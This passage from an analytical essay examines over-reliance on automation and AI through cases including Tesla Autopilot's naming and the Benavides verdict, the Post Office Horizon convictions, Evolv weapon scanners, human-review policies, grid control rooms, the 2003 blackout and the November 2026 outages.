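The "don't know" answers are hard to interpret. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, calls them industrial security professionals. Someone who protects a plant's network may never have asked the operators whether they could run the pumps by hand. The survey also covered industrial organizations in general, so the figures don't apply specifically to critical services. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell tools for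 monitoring industrial networks.

Senior security executives were much more confident in a separate survey. All who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised, including 62% who expected it to run temporarily on manual controls. Hinton points out that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS did not say how many executives responded. Both answers could also be right, since a plant that can run by hand for only a day can keep going temporarily but would fail the 48-hour test.

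The figures also do not show that the ability to work by hand is declining. In an earlier SANS survey, from 2023, 56% of organizations had documented and rehearsed a plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. Rehearsing such a plan is much easier than sustaining safe production by hand for over 48 hours.

An organization that can work by hand for two days may still have to shut down in a longer outage, or bring in people to relieve the few operators who know how to work manually. Hinton reports that in 31% of the ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey, the facility or system was down for eight to 30 days, and in another 11% for one to three months. Sixty-eight percent of respondents said that losing even one or two key employees would delay the response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

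## How overestimates enter purchasing, staffing and law

Organizations usually give up working by hand without deciding outright to do so. A vendor makes a claim about a system, a manager buys the system, and someone else writes a staffing plan that assumes the claim is true. The plan cuts the manual backup because the saving was a large part of the reason to buy.

Suppose 100 patients a year deteriorate suddenly on a hospital's wards, and nurses on their rounds catch 80 of them in time. The hospital buys monitoring software that the vendor says catches 99%, but it catches only 90%. If the nurses and the software miss patients independently, together they miss two a year. The finance department expects the software alone to miss one, so it cuts the rounds, and the wards now miss ten. Buying the software was still sensible, because the wards missed 20 without it, but cutting the rounds was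 a mistake. The nurses can't correct it by being more skeptical of the software, because they no longer have time to check on patients themselves.

### Driver assistance and the name "Autopilot"

A driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Drivers who are persuaded to look away leave the system without that backup.

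A system's name may lead drivers to overestimate what it can do. In *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five systems, giving them only the names. All five systems required the driver to supervise. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist".

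Most of those drivers had never used the systems, but many regular users also overestimated them, even though they could learn from experience and the manual. In a 2022 survey of regular users by the same institute, 42% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 53% of Super Cruise users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. The name can't be the whole explanation, because "Super Cruise" implies less automation than "Autopilot", yet its users were more confident. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, which may influence them more than the name does.

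The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety ran a more direct test in 2020, in which about 90 people tried the same system in the same car. Researchers told some of them it was called "AutonoDrive" and emphasized what it could do. They told the others it was called "DriveAssist" and emphasized its limits. The first group expected more of the system. The test can't separate the effect of the name from that of the briefing, but a buyer in a showroom usually gets both from the same seller.

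#### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected the car to warn him and brake. Tesla argued that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash.

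In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla owes $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The jury ruled on the car's design and Tesla's warnings, not on the name Autopilot, although the plaintiffs argued that Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to expect too much.

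Tesla's appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, since the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That cut would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million.

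#### California and the name

In December 2025, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, adopted an administrative law judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge described the name as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the agency instead put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to act on the name before it would suspend the dealer license.

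Tesla replied that "not one single customer" had come forward with a problem, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). That is weak evidence that nobody was misled, because a driver who overestimates a system doesn't know there is a problem to report. On February 17, 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise it, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

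#### What drivers and Tesla knew

Drivers had warnings in the manual and on the screen, but a driver's own uneventful trips can be more convincing. Better information does not necessarily solve this problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested Autopilot in 2016 and missed highway exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". McNeill added that this was not a recommended use. He presumably understood the system's limits better than almost any customer, so his lapse looks more like complacency than misunderstanding.

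Tesla had much better evidence than any one driver. By the time of the Florida crash, it had known for about three years of a driver who died after watching a movie and ignoring alerts. The US road safety regulator later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal ones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added stronger alerts and locked out drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues point out that the update came without training and that drivers could easily ignore the instructions. The regulator opened an investigation into the update four months after the recall.

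Misunderstanding and ordinary complacency probably explain most of what drivers did, but commercial incentive seems to better explain Tesla's use of the name. A name that promises more helps sell cars, and Tesla dropped the name in California within about two months once keeping it could have cost a month of sales.

### The Post Office and the presumption about computers

The UK Post Office ran its branch accounts on Horizon, software made by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office typically held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible. More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Horizon turned out to be faulty, and Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024.

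#### How the presumption worked

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains how the law of England and Wales changed just as Horizon spread. Under section 69 of a 1984 act, prosecutors could use a computer's record only if they showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section because it believed that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by data-entry mistakes. The Law Gazette wrote that the Post Office "got its way" on the change, which it had wanted.

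Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove the computer was reliable. But subpostmasters saw only their own branch's screen and printouts, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records that could have raised a doubt. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's problems properly or disclose them to the defense.

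The presumption also discourages courts from asking about base rates. Suppose there are 12,000 branches, one subpostmaster in 1,000 steals in a given year, and the software falsely reports a shortfall in one branch in 200. Leaving aside honest mistakes, there will be 12 shortfalls from theft and 60 from software errors. A shortfall is five times as likely to come from a software error as from theft, even though the software is right in 99.5% of branches. A jury that hears only that the system is reliable will probably conclude that theft is the more likely cause.

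#### How much did the presumption matter?

Mayer Brown counts only 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999. The totals can't show whether the later increase came from the change in the law or from Horizon, because the presumption and Horizon's national rollout arrived at almost the same time. Most of the 90 convictions also came after Horizon first went into use in 1996, while section 69 still applied.

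The old rule was a weak safeguard. In a shoplifting case in 1993, the UK's highest court accepted a store detective's word that the tills had been working. Before Horizon, some branches used a simpler program called Capture. The Post Office prosecuted Capture users too, mostly while section 69 was in force, and those convictions are now also in dispute. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that the Post Office is opposing the first Capture appeal, even though an influential group has told it there is a "clear case" that the convictions are unsafe.

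The presumption probably made it easier to convict innocent people. But requiring proof that a computer works may achieve little if a witness who knows nothing about its faults can satisfy the requirement, so access to the error records would have mattered more.

#### Who believed Horizon?

Kahn and colleagues treat the scandal as a case of automation bias, because people believed Horizon's figures even though hundreds of subpostmasters were very unlikely to have all turned to crime. This explanation fits the judges and juries, who mostly had no other account of where the money had gone, better than it fits the Post Office's managers. The public inquiry's first volume concluded that the managers had good reason to realize the software had faults, yet kept up "the fiction" that its figures could be trusted (reported in Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate,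 inquiry concludes*).

The Post Office had reasons not to admit a fault, since doing so would have undermined past convictions and the accounts of every branch. Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that it had spent more than £100 million of public money to "defend the indefensible". Misunderstanding may have started the prosecutions, but incentives better explain why they went on for so long. It is still partly unclear how much individual managers knew, and when. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the inquiry's remaining five volumes were still some months away.

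#### Reform in 2026

In early 2025, the government asked for evidence on the presumption. It proposed limiting any reform to material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an automated fraud alert, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also proposed excluding breathalyzer readouts. That exclusion is harder to justify because a breathalyzer calculates the result it records.

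In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Her amendment would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable, as set out in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, another supporter, said that France, Germany and India were already much stricter and that their criminal courts had not "ground to a halt". The peers withdrew the amendment after a minister offered to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant would make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence, according to Parallel Parliament.

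The committee that writes those rules approved draft changes in May, but only for ministers to discuss with the peers. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records its worry about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked. The concern is serious because nearly every prosecution now includes some computer output, and most of it is accurate. Chakrabarti's amendment would have met much of the concern by admitting unchallenged evidence without proof, though defendants could still have caused delay by challenging everything. The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), was made on June 29 and lists no changes on computer evidence, so the presumption remained intact through the first half of the year.

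A committee of the US federal courts has proposed a narrower rule for machine-generated evidence (US Courts, 2025). If a party offered a machine's conclusions without an expert witness, the conclusions would have to meet the reliability standard that applies to experts. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule would at least put the initial burden of showing reliability on the party that wants to use the machine.

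### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv sells AI-based walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and other venues. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of deceptive advertising and announced a settlement. The agency alleged that Evolv had claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and were more accurate and cost-effective than metal detectors. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* lists two more claims, that the scanners ignored harmless items such as laptops and that they cut staffing costs by 70%.

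The complaint called the difference between Evolv's "weapons detection" and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. It alleged that the scanners detect only metal and that harmless metal objects can set them off. It also alleged that in October 2022 they missed a seven-inch knife at a school in New York, and someone used it to stab a student. Evolv settled, so no court has ruled on these allegations.

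A claim about staffing savings can do damage even if the scanner is decent, because schools use it to set their budgets. A school that spends $250,000 a year on security staff and expects to save 70% will budget $75,000. If the scanner still needs as many people as before, the school has to find another $175,000 or leave the entrance short of staff. The Granite School District in Utah avoided that mistake. It paid $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for people to run the scanners, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Staff therefore made up nearly four-fifths of its costs over four years. The Evolv case documents the company's claims and schools' purchases, but there is little public evidence that schools removed other protection because they believed those claims.

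Some buyers could have learned more before signing. The FTC's investigation began in October 2023 and the securities regulator's a few months later, according to StateScoop. Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year deal for $5.46 million in 2024, Government Technology reported, while the FTC was still investigating. An open investigation is a good reason to test the scanner, even though it doesn't prove a fault. A few staff could carry knives through the scanner 300 times in a day. If it missed none, the school could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that it would miss fewer than about 1% of such knives.

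The settlement bans Evolv from making false claims about what its scanners detect and lets some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Baltimore signed too late to qualify. Many customers have stayed anyway. In NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action*, the computer scientist Rachel Greenstadt says the technology's gains are real but "there's still a big gap between the promises and the ...".

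A school may keep its scanners without misunderstanding them. A scanner that misses some knives may still deter students from bringing them, and the Granite district says weapons on campus fell after the scanners arrived. But if the district counts only the weapons its staff find, a scanner that misses weapons would also lower the count. School officials have little reason to test claims about the scanners, because parents want visible protection, boards need to show they have acted, and an official who removes a scanner will be blamed for the next stabbing. Evolv's incentive was plainly commercial, but for the schools it is hard to tell misunderstanding from incentive.

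### Does a named human reviewer make a system safe?

Buyers and officials who worry that a system may be wrong often require a person to approve its output. Because this looks like a backup, they may accept a system they would otherwise reject.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the system instead of the public. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure, even though the machine and its designers had most of the control. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France 447, after which public attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them poorly prepared to take over.

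The subpostmasters are an even clearer example, because they had to answer for accounts they could neither inspect properly nor correct, and the law presumed the computer was working correctly. But a human supervisor doesn't always take all the blame. The Benavides jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla. The three states that support Tesla's appeal want the court to enter judgment for the company, which would leave it with none of the responsibility.

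Elish's argument is about who gets blamed, and doesn't show that accidents would be rarer without the operator. Ben Green goes further in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, because they defer to wrong advice and override right advice. The policies also, in Green's view, give agencies a reason to adopt flawed tools and let vendors and agencies blame the reviewer if something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show, before using a tool, that it is suitable and that the planned form of review works.

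The usual reply is that these failures come from bad review. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), by the technology executive Tony Bader, accepts much of the criticism. If an AI has already ranked the options and summarized the evidence, a signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. Bader still wants a person to decide, provided they can see the alternatives, have enough evidence to judge the recommendation and have a practical way to challenge it. Employers would also have to learn from overrides instead of treating them as inefficiency.

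Time is the easiest of these conditions to check. Suppose a reviewer has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check takes five minutes, so the reviewer can check only 96. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the shift includes eight errors, and checking at random will find about two, even if every check is perfect. The other six go out with the reviewer's signature. Checking everything would take more than four reviewers, which could easily cancel the saving that justified the purchase. A manager who knows these figures and still relies on the signature is in effect choosing who will be blamed for the missed errors.

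Human review can work when reviewers have the evidence and authority to disagree with the system. Radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial had both the images and that authority, and they found more cancers with AI than radiologists working without it. Green's criticism still applies to the many systems whose owners have never tested whether their reviewers catch errors. Making someone accountable isn't enough either. In the cockpit experiments, telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly reduce their errors.

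Reviewers never see some failures because the system doesn't flag them. A guard beside a weapon scanner may have plenty of time and full authority to search any bag that sets it off. But if the guard searches only those bags, a knife that the scanner misses will get into the school.

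## Decisions in power, water, transport and other infrastructure

Control-room operators, like guards beside a weapon scanner, mostly attend to what the monitoring system flags, because nobody can watch every breaker on a grid or every valve in a water network. How safe this is depends on what the system decides, how quickly a wrong decision does damage, and whether other information would reveal the mistake in time.

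### Where AI sits in a plant

In December 2025 CISA and ASD’s ACSC, the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on AI in operational technology with seven other US and allied agencies. The agencies arranged the uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial organization's computers into layers, from the devices that touch the physical process up to the office network:

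| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers that run one process automatically | Small models detect anomalies, balance loads or keep the process in a safe state |
| 2 | Screens and software for supervising one process | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
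| 3 | Systems for supervising a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents help with workflows, and other AI tools look for security threats |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies included potential uses as well as established ones, so the table doesn't show how common each use is.

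AI on the office network can cause physical damage even if it has no connection to the plant. Suppose a language model summarizes inspection reports for a water utility and leaves out a corroded valve. The planner doesn't schedule a repair, and the valve fails months later. The agencies recommend sending data out of the plant without giving AI systems lasting access to the plant itself. That makes it harder for an attacker to get in through the AI, but a person can still act on a wrong answer when making decisions about the plant.

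A utility may also acquire AI without setting out to, because vendors increasingly build it into their devices. Some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to insist on details of any built-in AI and on being able to switch it off.

### How long an operator has to notice

The layers show where a model runs. For over-reliance, it matters more what kind of decision the model makes:

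| Decision | Example | What over-reliance would look like | Time to notice a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Tomorrow's electricity demand | Scheduling too little spare capacity because recent forecasts were good | Hours, as actual demand comes in |
| Alarm | Warning of a failing pump | Treating silence as proof that the pump is fine | Until the pump fails or someone checks it another way |
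| Recommended action | Which power line to switch off | Approving the action without looking at the readings | Usually minutes, before the action takes effect |
| Automatic control | Chemical dosing at a water plant | Running it without an independent measurement | Seconds to hours, depending on the process |

These times are approximate, and operators may notice a mistake too late to fix it. If a grid operator discovers at 5 p.m. that the evening's demand forecast is far too low, a power plant that takes six hours to start will not be ready in time.

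For an operator to catch a fault in time, the longest gap between checks plus the response time has to be shorter than the time until harm. Suppose a tank holds 1,000 cubic meters of water and customers draw 200 cubic meters an hour. If an AI controller wrongly leaves the pump off, the tank will be empty in five hours. An operator who reads a separate gauge every four hours and needs 90 minutes to start the pump by hand could take five and a half hours to correct a fault that begins just after a reading, by which time the tank would be empty. With a reading every three hours, the operator would have at least half an hour to spare.

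This condition must be met before the checking rule applies, because a check that comes too late prevents no loss. The rule then weighs the cost of a check against the loss it would prevent. Some processes are too fast for any schedule of checks to work. Protective devices, for example, disconnect a faulty transmission line in a fraction of a second, faster than any person could. The agencies also urge caution with AI that directly controls equipment, since problems can escalate before operators notice. The safety of such systems depends much more on independent limits on what the controller can do than on an attentive operator.

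### What grid operators use AI for

ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, lists uses of machine learning in operations and planning in its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One is decision support, which can give control-room staff recommendations in real time. ERCOT expects this to help most at critical moments, when staff have to act quickly. But staff also have the least time to check a recommendation at those moments, and the grid may be in a state that was rare in the model's training data.

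PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, was more cautious. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes from the company's own trials that AI's enormous potential "will not be fully realized overnight". *AI in power systems* (2024), from ISON, an international network of grid operators, reports that researchers were still scoping decision support for control rooms. Both documents are two years old and AI changes quickly, so some of those trials have probably become routine.

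Grid operators have good reason to want help from AI, because an overloaded person working alone also misses things. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied AI in control rooms from 2022 to 2024 and hoped AI could ease problems including data overload and the growing mental load on operators.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. Some of the people interviewed for it saw AI as infallible, though interviews can't show how common that belief is. The paper also warned about how AI would perform in rare situations. The two points may be connected, since an operator who began using a model after the last extreme storm may never have seen it fail badly.

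### The blackout of August 14, 2003

The largest blackout in North American history shows what can happen when a control room relies on a monitor that has stopped working. The blackout left 50 million people in the US and Canada without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. It began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines within 36 minutes.

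FirstEnergy's control system continually read the state of the company's lines and breakers and was supposed to raise an alarm when a device changed state or a measurement passed a set limit. At about 14:14 the alarm program stalled. It produced no more alarms, unprocessed data piled up, and the operators received no warning that it had stopped.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls |
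| 14:27 | A line shared with a neighboring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), disconnects and reconnects |
| 14:41 | The main server running the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses the first of the three lines |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed the problem |
| 15:32 | FirstEnergy loses the second line |
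| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP disconnects for good |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working |

The backup server didn't help, because the system transferred the stalled program to it intact. Each server automatically paged the IT staff when it failed, but they did not tell the control room. The restart did not bring the alarms back, but the server's diagnostics showed every process running, and nobody asked the operators whether the alarms had returned.

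#### The evidence the operators had

Operators' screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds, but that afternoon they sometimes took up to 59 seconds. Charts in the control room kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

FirstEnergy's operators also received telephone calls about problems on the grid. When AEP reported the 14:27 event, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant and did not investigate why it disagreed with FirstEnergy's own system. Staff at a nuclear plant called about what looked like line failures nearby, and two regional grid coordinators called about possible overloads. The Register (2004) attributed the operators' response to trust in their systems.

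The operators did not respond to the first line failures because no alarm sounded, which was an omission error. Dismissing AEP's call looks more like automation bias. The operator had some reason to doubt the call, since the line had reconnected almost at once and any single caller can be mistaken. But a neighboring utility, a nuclear plant and two coordinators were much less likely to all be mistaken on the same afternoon.

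The silence was a clue too. If a working alarm system sounds *r* times an hour at random moments, then after *t* hours of silence

odds that it has failed = starting odds × e^(*rt*)

Suppose alarms normally sound six times an hour, and the operator initially puts the chance that the alarm system has failed at 1 in 10,000. An hour of silence should raise that to about 4%, and 90 minutes to about 45%. Real alarms tend to come in bursts, so silence is weaker evidence than this calculation implies. But on an afternoon when lines were failing, FirstEnergy's alarms were silent for 88 minutes before anyone told the IT staff.

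By then the problem was hard to fix. Operators and IT staff discussed restarting the entire control system but decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and a restart would have taken away the monitoring that still worked. At about 16:06 another line, Sammis–Star, failed and set off the wider collapse.

#### How much of the blame belongs to over-reliance

Over-reliance was only one cause. All three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, and none was carrying more power than it was rated for. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* also faults FirstEnergy for not routinely analyzing what would happen if it lost a major line. On the alarms, it blames the company for having no procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces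 the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organizations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation.

I think that is right. An operator can reasonably assume that someone will tell them if the alarm system fails, and the IT staff knew about the server failures by 14:54.

The regional coordinator, by contrast, had too many warnings. Its analysis software listed several hundred potential problems at around 15:00, some in FirstEnergy's area. The coordinator also received alarms about FirstEnergy's breakers, but its staff missed them because they had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. A good AI tool could have matched breakers to lines and put the most urgent problems first. The operators' difficulties in 2003 are therefore a reason to use AI in control rooms, as well as a reason to be cautious about it.

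#### What carries over to AI

The alarm program was conventional software with no trained model, so the blackout is not an example of AI failing. But several of the same problems can occur with any type of software, including AI. An absence of alarms can mean that all is well or that the monitor has failed. A backup that runs the same program can fail in the same way. People who rely on a system may not know it is broken, even when those who maintain it do.

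The main difference is that FirstEnergy's program stopped completely, so a test signal sent every few minutes would have exposed the fault by failing to trigger an alarm. A trained model that has drifted can pass such a test because it still recognizes obvious faults while missing subtler ones. To find this kind of failure, someone has to compare the model's output with what happened or with an independent measurement.

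In 2003, the lack of alarms was a clue that the alarm system had failed. AI monitors may also remove that clue, because part of their appeal is that they can filter out nuisance alarms. If a monitor sounds once a month instead of six times an hour, 90 minutes of silence is almost no evidence that it has failed.

### Advice from governments and researchers

The agencies warn in their guidance that operators who depend on AI can miss safety information that the AI misses, and can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Earlier evidence suggests both risks. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as voltage readings, separate vibration sensors or their own senses. They also want owners to know how an AI system's false alarms compare with the base rate of real faults.

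The agencies are blunter about language models, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. I doubt this advice is out of date, even though models have improved a lot since December 2025. By the 3/n rule, showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. A vendor who wants an exception should have to show results like that. The advice concerns safety decisions, so operators could still use a language model to search manuals or draft a maintenance report.

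The guidance is weaker where it gets specific. In one example, a fictional utility wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the stated risk is that it might replace equipment too early. In a critical service, it is usually worse if the model misses a failing generator and the staff have stopped looking. The utility aims for 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. It could meet all three targets while its engineers gradually lost the ability to spot a failing generator themselves.

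The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. A plant can probably revert to an older automatic controller if it has kept one. Manual control is more doubtful, because few respondents in the 2026 SANS survey said their organization could fully sustain it.

Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that belief in AI could cause this kind of loss before AI itself does. If employers assume that permanent automation is coming soon, they may stop training people for essential work. Young people may also avoid a career they expect to disappear. The service would then lose its human backup even if the automation arrived late or worked less well than expected. This is a prediction, but the mechanism is the same as in the hospital that cuts its ward rounds because of a vendor's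 claim.

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on December 3, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they are still struggling with. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse the change. They therefore want safeguards now, while changing course is still practical.

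The comparison with the internet is useful for judging cost, because adding security to installed equipment has been slow and expensive. It is less useful for judging how likely a failure is, because many of the internet's problems came from attackers, whereas an operator can over-rely on AI with no attacker involved. Pendleton and colleagues also describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid. The accounts from ERCOT and PJM suggest a more modest role, in which AI is useful and spreading but a grid could still run without it. If so, there is still time to do what the Carnegie paper recommends.

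### The outages of November 2026

Officials have blamed AI for infrastructure failures, though so far on little evidence. Microsoft's email and messaging services failed worldwide on Thursday, November 12, 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the US the next day, and JPMorgan Chase's systems were disrupted for hours the following Monday. That evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", using the administration's term for AI.

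*The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this theory came from a technology-industry contact whom Mullin would not name. The contact suggested that programs that write and repair their own code could overwhelm slower systems. In the same interview, Mullin said the incidents were "all individually unrelated", which doesn't fit well with a single cause.

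The organizations involved gave more ordinary explanations:

| Outage | Explanation | Source of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, nearly 24 hours | A bug introduced in July, together with more traffic and less server capacity | Microsoft |
| US flights | A new router that flooded the FAA's network with messages | FAA and its contractor, L3Harris |
| JPMorgan Chase, several hours | A software bug, which an FBI official traced to a software release that morning or earlier that day | Chase and the FBI official |

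The ground stop has the most detailed explanation. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports FAA head Bryan Bedford's December 1 testimony to Congress. Technicians had tried and failed to install the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21. On November 13 they installed it even though a flawed fiber-optic line was causing trouble with its configuration. The router then flooded the network with messages, which made radar and communications unstable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude traffic. L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The two accounts differ on who was at fault, but both attribute the ground stop to a router problem and neither attributes it to AI.

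The system people misjudged here was conventional, not AI. Bedford was surprised that one device in a remote location could disrupt the whole network. L3Harris had completed thousands of similar upgrades without disrupting air traffic, and that record may have made this one look safe. But even 3,000 upgrades without a disruption would show only that the risk is probably below one in 1,000 per upgrade, so a contractor doing thousands more should be ready for one to go wrong.

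Halting the flights, on the other hand, was a good example of calibrated trust, because the FAA stopped relying on its radar and communications once they became unreliable. The stop delayed more than 10,000 flights (Konkel, 2026, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*), but directing aircraft with intermittent radar could have been far worse.

#### The indirect role of AI

AI may have contributed less directly to some of that month's other failures. AI models have found many security flaws, and organizations have hurried to fix them. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a report that bank executives and sources at the National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress these updates were triggering the outages. The NSA had lost an internal network that week. A congressional official said organizations were applying more patches at once than their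 systems were designed for. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026), *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) and the experts quoted in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) describe the same connection.

Tangermann's headline goes too far. In this account, the AI was right about the flaws and people broke the systems by fixing them too fast, which is not over-reliance on AI. It would be over-reliance if, for example, a bank had installed AI-written fixes without testing them because the last hundred had worked. The explanations from the FAA, Microsoft and Chase don't describe anything like that.

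Company statements are not independent investigations, however. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that the companies were probably not being fully candid, and that outside researchers may be able to investigate some of the incidents using public logs. *FBI Finds No Cyberattacks Behind Widespread Tech Outages* (Williams, 2026) reports that the FBI found no evidence of malicious cyber activity. That makes an attack less likely but doesn't show whether anyone relied too heavily on an AI tool.

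### How much does the incident record prove?

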